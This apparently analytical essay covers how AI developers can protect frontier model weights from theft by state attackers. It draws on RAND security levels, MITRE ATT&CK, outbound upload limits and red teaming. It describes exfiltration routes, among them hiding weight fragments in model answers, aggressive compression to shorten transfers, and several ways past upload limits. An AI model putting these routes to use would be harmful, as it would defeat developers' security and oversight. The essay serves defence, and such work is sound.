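| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new ones | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses |
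| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states" | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Ambitious security research aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers" |

The last row explicitly covers top-tier states, but only as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. In its own plan for that row, it promises to carry out research projects, but not that the resulting security will stop a state.

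The required security level also fits poorly with the attackers in that row. RAND defines SL4 as enough to stop most standard operations by top-tier states, but not their top-priority ones. The weights of a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for a top priority. Anthropic qualifies the level with "roughly" and asks developers for a strong argument that theft won't significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. To make that argument, a developer might need to go beyond SL4, because SL4 alone would prepare it for standard operations rather than top-priority ones.

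Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also stops at SL4, the level it recommends for models that could fully automate AI research. Its recommendations cover the ordinary operations of top-tier states but not their OC5 operations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses the labels High and Critical to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are, so readers can't tell from the labels alone which thieves the matching security is supposed to stop.

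Anthropic's policy doesn't mention ATT&CK. Its security staff may still use the catalogue every day to write detection rules or plan tests, which a public policy on catastrophic risk would be unlikely to describe. But the company's stated assumptions about the most capable states come from RAND's levels, and so depend on RAND's experts.

### The public record of attacks on AI developers

Developers might hope to test these assumptions against real attacks on companies like theirs. The best-known case is an early 2023 intrusion into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the intruder took details from the discussions but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The intruder had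 not stolen customer or partner data, and executives believed he or she was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI detected this intrusion and decided not to publish it, which is a simple case of reporting bias. The intrusion became public only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist. It is weak evidence about states, because the only assessment of who did it is the company's own. The intruder also stole no weights, and took something closer to the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which can leak through a single conversation.

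RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked the weights of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks became known because the weights appeared online. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep its copy secret, and since copying leaves the original in place, the developer might never notice. Known leaks therefore provide some evidence about people who want to share weights but very little about people who want to use them secretly.

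MITRE ATLAS has more cases, but many are exercises, in which researchers or testers carried out the attack themselves. MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. In one exercise, researchers reproduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before the company had released the full version. The real attacks include one from December 2022, when somebody planted a malicious package among the components of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library.

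Exercises help ATLAS list methods that no defender has yet caught anyone using, which ATT&CK now largely excludes. But exercises show what researchers thought of, had permission to try and were free to publish, so counting them together with incidents would reveal little about what real attackers prefer. Counting only incidents would bring back ATT&CK's biases, with far fewer cases and far fewer potential victims to report them.

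The shortage of public cases proves little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose states make ten serious attempts a year to steal weights, developers or governments detect a tenth of them, and a fifth of those detected become public. The chance of no public case in three years would be about 55%. With one attempt a year, it would be 94%. Three years without a public case would therefore favour the lower rate of attempts by less than two to one, which shouldn't change anyone's view much.

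The true number could still be low. RAND notes that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. A state might also gain more from algorithmic insights than from weights, because it could apply the insights to several generations of its own models if it had the computing power and engineers. It would then have less reason to steal the weights, and developers that guarded only the weights would leave the insights unprotected.

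## Choosing controls from an incomplete record

Suppose an AI developer keeps a model's weights in a 1 TB file and expects a top-tier state to try to copy it in secret. ATT&CK's profiles of such states are too short to plan from. But the catalogue lists many ways to carry out each step of the theft, so the developer can go through the steps and ask what would still protect the file from an unlisted method.

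### The steps of a weight theft

A theft over the network has roughly five steps. For each step, the table lists some ATT&CK techniques, an alternative that ATT&CK covers less well, and the control that depends least on which of these the thief uses. The techniques in the second column all count as reported under MITRE's 2020 categories of evidence. The grades for the alternatives are rough judgements, not MITRE's.

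| Step | Techniques in ATT&CK | Alternative | Evidence for the alternative | Control that depends least on the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Phishing, Exploit Public-Facing Application | A firewall flaw that only the state knows | Reported as a method, but not the flaw itself | No path from the office network to the weights |
| Credentials | OS Credential Dumping, Valid Accounts | A secret weakness in the log-in product | Underreported | Approval by a second person through a separate system |
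| Reaching the store | Remote Services, Exploitation of Remote Services | Tampered hardware that links separate networks | Underreported | As few copies of the file as possible |
| Reading the file | Data from Local System, Data from Network Shared Drive | Recovering weights from a chip's memory or emissions while the model runs | Unreported | None that covers every method |
| Moving it out | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel, Exfiltration Over Web Service | Hiding pieces of the file in the model's answers | Unreported | A limit on all outgoing data |

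A low grade means that the public evidence is thin, which is a poor guide to how often a state uses the method. The alternatives are also limited to those that outsiders have thought of. The last column is the most useful because a control that doesn't depend on which method the state uses may also work against a method that nobody outside the state has imagined.

A thief has the most choice at the entry step. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, the password manager company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. A developer should fix flaws like that, but it can't inspect every home computer, and a state may know of a flaw that has no patch. It is safer to assume that somebody will get in and to make sure an office laptop has no path to the weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that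 with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that the developer should treat every exposed program as breakable, whether or not anyone has found a bug in it.

Requiring a second person's approval helps against misused credentials, whether the thief copied a password from a computer's memory, forged a token or bribed an employee. It fails if both approvals depend on the same flawed product. Giving fewer people access also helps, but RAND's experts disagreed about how few. Some thought the model's weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to have most staff use the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

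The number of copies matters because a thief needs only one. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of five copies would be 23%. A forgotten copy on a research server may also lack the protections of the main store.

Reading the file is the hardest step to protect against unknown methods, because the servers must decrypt the weights to run the model. Encrypted storage stops a thief who takes a disk but not one who controls a running server. Confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even from the machine's administrator, would partly protect against the second kind of thief. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its value, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Its protection also depends on the chip, so a state that knew of a flaw there could still get the weights.

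### How much time an outbound limit buys

Sending model weights over the network means sending a great deal of data, however the thief reached the file. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, therefore proposed limiting the total data that leaves a developer's servers. A developer might be able to set the limit low enough that even an intruder with full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers could still use the model.

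If a server's output is limited to 1 MB per second, for example, sending out a trillion bytes takes 11.6 days. At 100 kB per second, it takes 116 days. A separate device has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit in its software. RAND includes hardware-enforced output limits from SL4 upwards.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression must leave a model ready to run, but a thief can damage the weights more severely and repair them later with extra training.

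| Enforced limit | Full 1 TB file | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 7 days |

The 16-fold figure is uncertain for a large model. Brown and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after compression and retraining. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at only about 7-fold compression, though it had a twentieth of the retraining. Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress better, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on how well the compressed model performs. A thief would also gain less from compression if the developer's 1 TB file was already compressed.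 Even so, a developer should plan for the times in the right-hand column, because a state could afford the retraining.

Delay also helps only if somebody might notice the transfer. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, a 116-day transfer would succeed 89% of the time. At 5% per day, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days before detection, so a network with ordinary monitoring may not detect a transfer within 116 days. A server that only runs a model should be easier to monitor than an office network because its job is predictable, although its workload varies enough to hide some activity.

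The limit must also allow normal customer traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kB. A limit of 1 MB per second would then serve about 2.9 million users. A service with 100 million users would send 3 TB of text a day, three times the size of the weight file. A large developer would therefore need many groups of servers with separate limits, and a thief who controlled several groups could send a different part of the file from each. Adding one image per user per day would raise the traffic about fiftyfold, so Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send out finished images and sound.

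These difficulties may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt business. Both could be right about different services, since a limit is much easier to apply to a new model that only staff use than to a popular product. Discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* also suggests that reasoning models make limits more practical, because they do more computing for each word they send to the user.

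Inspecting the outgoing data would slow the transfer further, because the thief would have to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief runs 200,000 fake accounts and can use a tenth of the text for hidden data, which allows 600 MB a day. At that rate, the 1 TB file would take about four and a half years to transfer, or 104 days after 16-fold compression.

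Several routes bypass the limit altogether:

- Somebody could carry the file out. A 1 TB drive fits in a pocket.
- The thief could copy the file from a backup or a supplier's system with no limit.
- A maintenance connection could bypass the device that enforces the limit.
- An insider could raise the limit or create an exception.
- The thief could imitate the model by training another one on its answers, without taking the file.

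The limit is still useful if it forces a state to use physical theft, because the state then has to send or recruit somebody who can be caught. But the developer would have to protect the building as well as the network. At SL5, RAND calls for supervised access for everyone and data-transfer rules that would stop even authorised staff taking large amounts of data out of the room.

An outbound limit does little to protect the developer's algorithmic insights. A 100 kB file of research notes would take one second to send at the stricter limit, and RAND warns that a visible screen can also reveal them.

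### Known techniques or unseen capabilities

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on defending against techniques in ATT&CK and how much on controls such as the outbound limit. Suppose, for illustration, that control A stops 80% of attacks that use reported techniques and no other attacks, while control B stops half of all attacks. If r is the share of attacks that use reported techniques, A stops 0.8 × r of all attacks, so it stops more than B only if r is greater than 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

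For an organisation that faces mostly criminals, r is probably well above 62.5%. Nobody outside the top-tier states knows r for those states, though it could be high for them too if Joyce was right that states usually prefer easy methods. But r can change after the developer chooses a control. Once control A blocks the reported techniques, a state that still wants the weights has a reason to try other techniques.

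The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful. Suppose a developer faces 95 attacks by criminals and five by top-tier states, and a successful state attack does 20 times as much damage as a successful criminal one. The state attacks then account for slightly more than half of the possible harm. If all the criminals and two of the five states use reported techniques, those attacks account for 69% of the harm and A is better. If only one state does, the share is 59% and B is better. The choice can therefore depend on the methods of a few attackers who hardly appear in the record.

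In MITRE's training material, Pennington gives analysts four ways to reduce the effect of bias: work with other people, adjust and calibrate the data sources, add different sources (including the organisation's own), and "prioritize the known over the unknown". The last is mainly advice on how to read the data. He also warns in his slides that some techniques will never be documented, so the advice doesn't mean that unknown methods are unimportant.

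A worked example in Pennington's training shows where this advice suits an ordinary company better than a developer worried about attacks by states. The imaginary company decides to train its users, keep its antivirus software and expand its checks on email attachments. It judges that it can't stop or detect Supply Chain Compromise or Component Firmware, and accepts the risk. That is reasonable for most companies, but the SolarWinds intruders used Supply Chain Compromise and Equation used Component Firmware. A developer that copied the decision would be accepting the risk from two methods that capable states have used.

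There are still good reasons to prioritise known techniques. Known attacks are numerous, and a developer that leaves an old flaw open may lose its weights to a criminal long before a state uses a rare technique. A team can also test its defences by running a known technique, checking whether they respond, fixing the problem and trying again. Cunningham advises starting with the one or two ambiguous techniques that matter most to the organisation, then using the results to decide which logs to collect and to justify the cost to management.

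Unlimited fear of state attackers can't be proved wrong, so people can use it to justify any purchase. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense is right that nobody can defend against every possible scenario. Money spent shielding every office from electronic eavesdropping can't be spent protecting the room where the model weights are.

A developer can't test whether it is safe from an unknown state method, but it can test specific limits on its own systems. For example, if no more than 100 kB per second should be able to leave a group of servers, testers can try to send more. They can also look for extra copies of the weights or try to open the weight store with one person's credentials. These tests can show that a control fails, but they can't prove that it is impossible to bypass. They also don't require a theory about the attacker. RAND includes automated and manual attempts to steal the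 weights among its SL4 measures.

The developer in the example should therefore begin with the well-known weaknesses that give an intruder easy access. It should also start early on the few controls that protect the weights whatever method an intruder uses, because changes to buildings and hardware can take years. After that, anyone proposing a defence against a hypothetical state method should have to name the step it blocks, explain how to test it and justify it against other uses of the money.

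That comparison should use what one more operation would cost the state. RAND warns that estimates of an attack's cost often include the cost of developing tools the state already has. A control that makes a criminal spend $500,000 on an exploit may cost a state very little to overcome.

### Ways to supplement the public record

Adding more published data has a limited effect, because the 22 sources that Cyentia compared shared many of the same gaps. A developer has at least four other ways to learn what the record leaves out.

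Classified briefings can correct some of the reporting bias. They can also correct some of the visibility bias if officials describe what their own side can do undetected, though agencies have good reason not to. RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. Briefings are most useful when they lead to a specific decision, such as not buying a certain product. They are less useful as general warnings, because the developer can't check the evidence and the few cleared employees may not be allowed to explain the warning to the engineers who must act on it.

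Independent red teams can find attack routes that nobody has reported. Strom and colleagues distinguish red teaming from adversary emulation, in which testers copy the known behaviour of a particular group. A red team works towards a goal, such as obtaining the weights without detection, and doesn't need threat intelligence to choose its methods. An exercise that only replays a group's profile misses whatever the profile omits.

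RAND recommends testing by a well-funded, elite external team with access to the system's design and code. That access makes up for some of the time a state could spend on research. From SL4, RAND also recommends that the testers have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and that they test physical security. But even ten people working for three months is only 2.5 person-years, while RAND's OC5 attackers have up to 1,000 people for years. The team also has to obey the law, so it can't, for example, threaten an employee's family.

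A red team's success is therefore much stronger evidence than its failure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for a technique absent from ten case files. That bound applies to attackers like the testers, and a top-tier state attacker would probably succeed more often.

Hunting means searching for intruders when no alarm has gone off. It is the most direct answer to visibility bias, because it can find activity that nobody has noticed. Strom and colleagues describe how MITRE's researchers hunted in FMX by assuming that an intruder was already inside and testing their ideas against the data they had collected.

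Hunters tend to look for behaviour they can imagine, but some checks rely less on this. RAND recommends comparing machines with a trusted copy of their original setup, which can reveal an unexplained change even if nobody recognises the technique. Decoy files can also help, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. These checks are weakest where the hunter can't look, such as in firmware, or where somebody has already deleted the logs.

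Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for estimates when data are scarce. RAND asked experts for initial scores, showed them its tentative results, and then held workshops to discuss them. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also draw people towards the most confident participant's view. A developer could record each estimate before the discussion and publish the range. It could also include questions it can check later, such as how likely a red team is to reach the weight store within 60 days. Experts who do badly on those questions should have less influence on the estimates that can't be checked.

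Hunting and red teaming deserve most of the effort because they produce evidence about the developer's own systems. Briefings and elicitation can help guide where hunters look and what testers try. None of the four can show how many top-tier operations remain undiscovered.

Some defences that developers need don't exist yet as ordinary products. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and that Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure computing clusters. If they succeed, each developer will have less to design for itself.

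### Signs of misuse

The most serious misuse of ATT&CK in this setting is to report coverage as proof of safety against state attackers, and a board or regulator should be suspicious of such claims. Strom and colleagues call full coverage unrealistic and don't regard a completed checklist as the end of the work.

| Claim | What is wrong with it | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| "We cover 90% of ATT&CK, so a state can't get in." | Coverage omits unknown methods and may include rules that don't work | Which attacks testers tried, and how far they got |
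| "No known group does this, so we can ignore it." | Group profiles contain only published behaviour | What would happen if somebody did it |
| "We have had no alerts, so nobody is inside." | Intruders have stayed hidden for years | What hunters searched, and which systems they couldn't inspect |
| "We passed a simulated attack by a state group." | The test may have copied only the group's published methods | Whether the testers could choose their own methods |
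| "Our limit makes theft take 116 days." | The figure ignores compression and other ways out | The time for a compressed file, and every exception to the limit |

Claims about unseen capabilities can be misused too. A security team might dismiss a failed test because a state attacker would have got in anyway, or a supplier might sell an expensive product against a threat it says is too secret to describe. Neither argument helps the developer tell a good control from a useless one.
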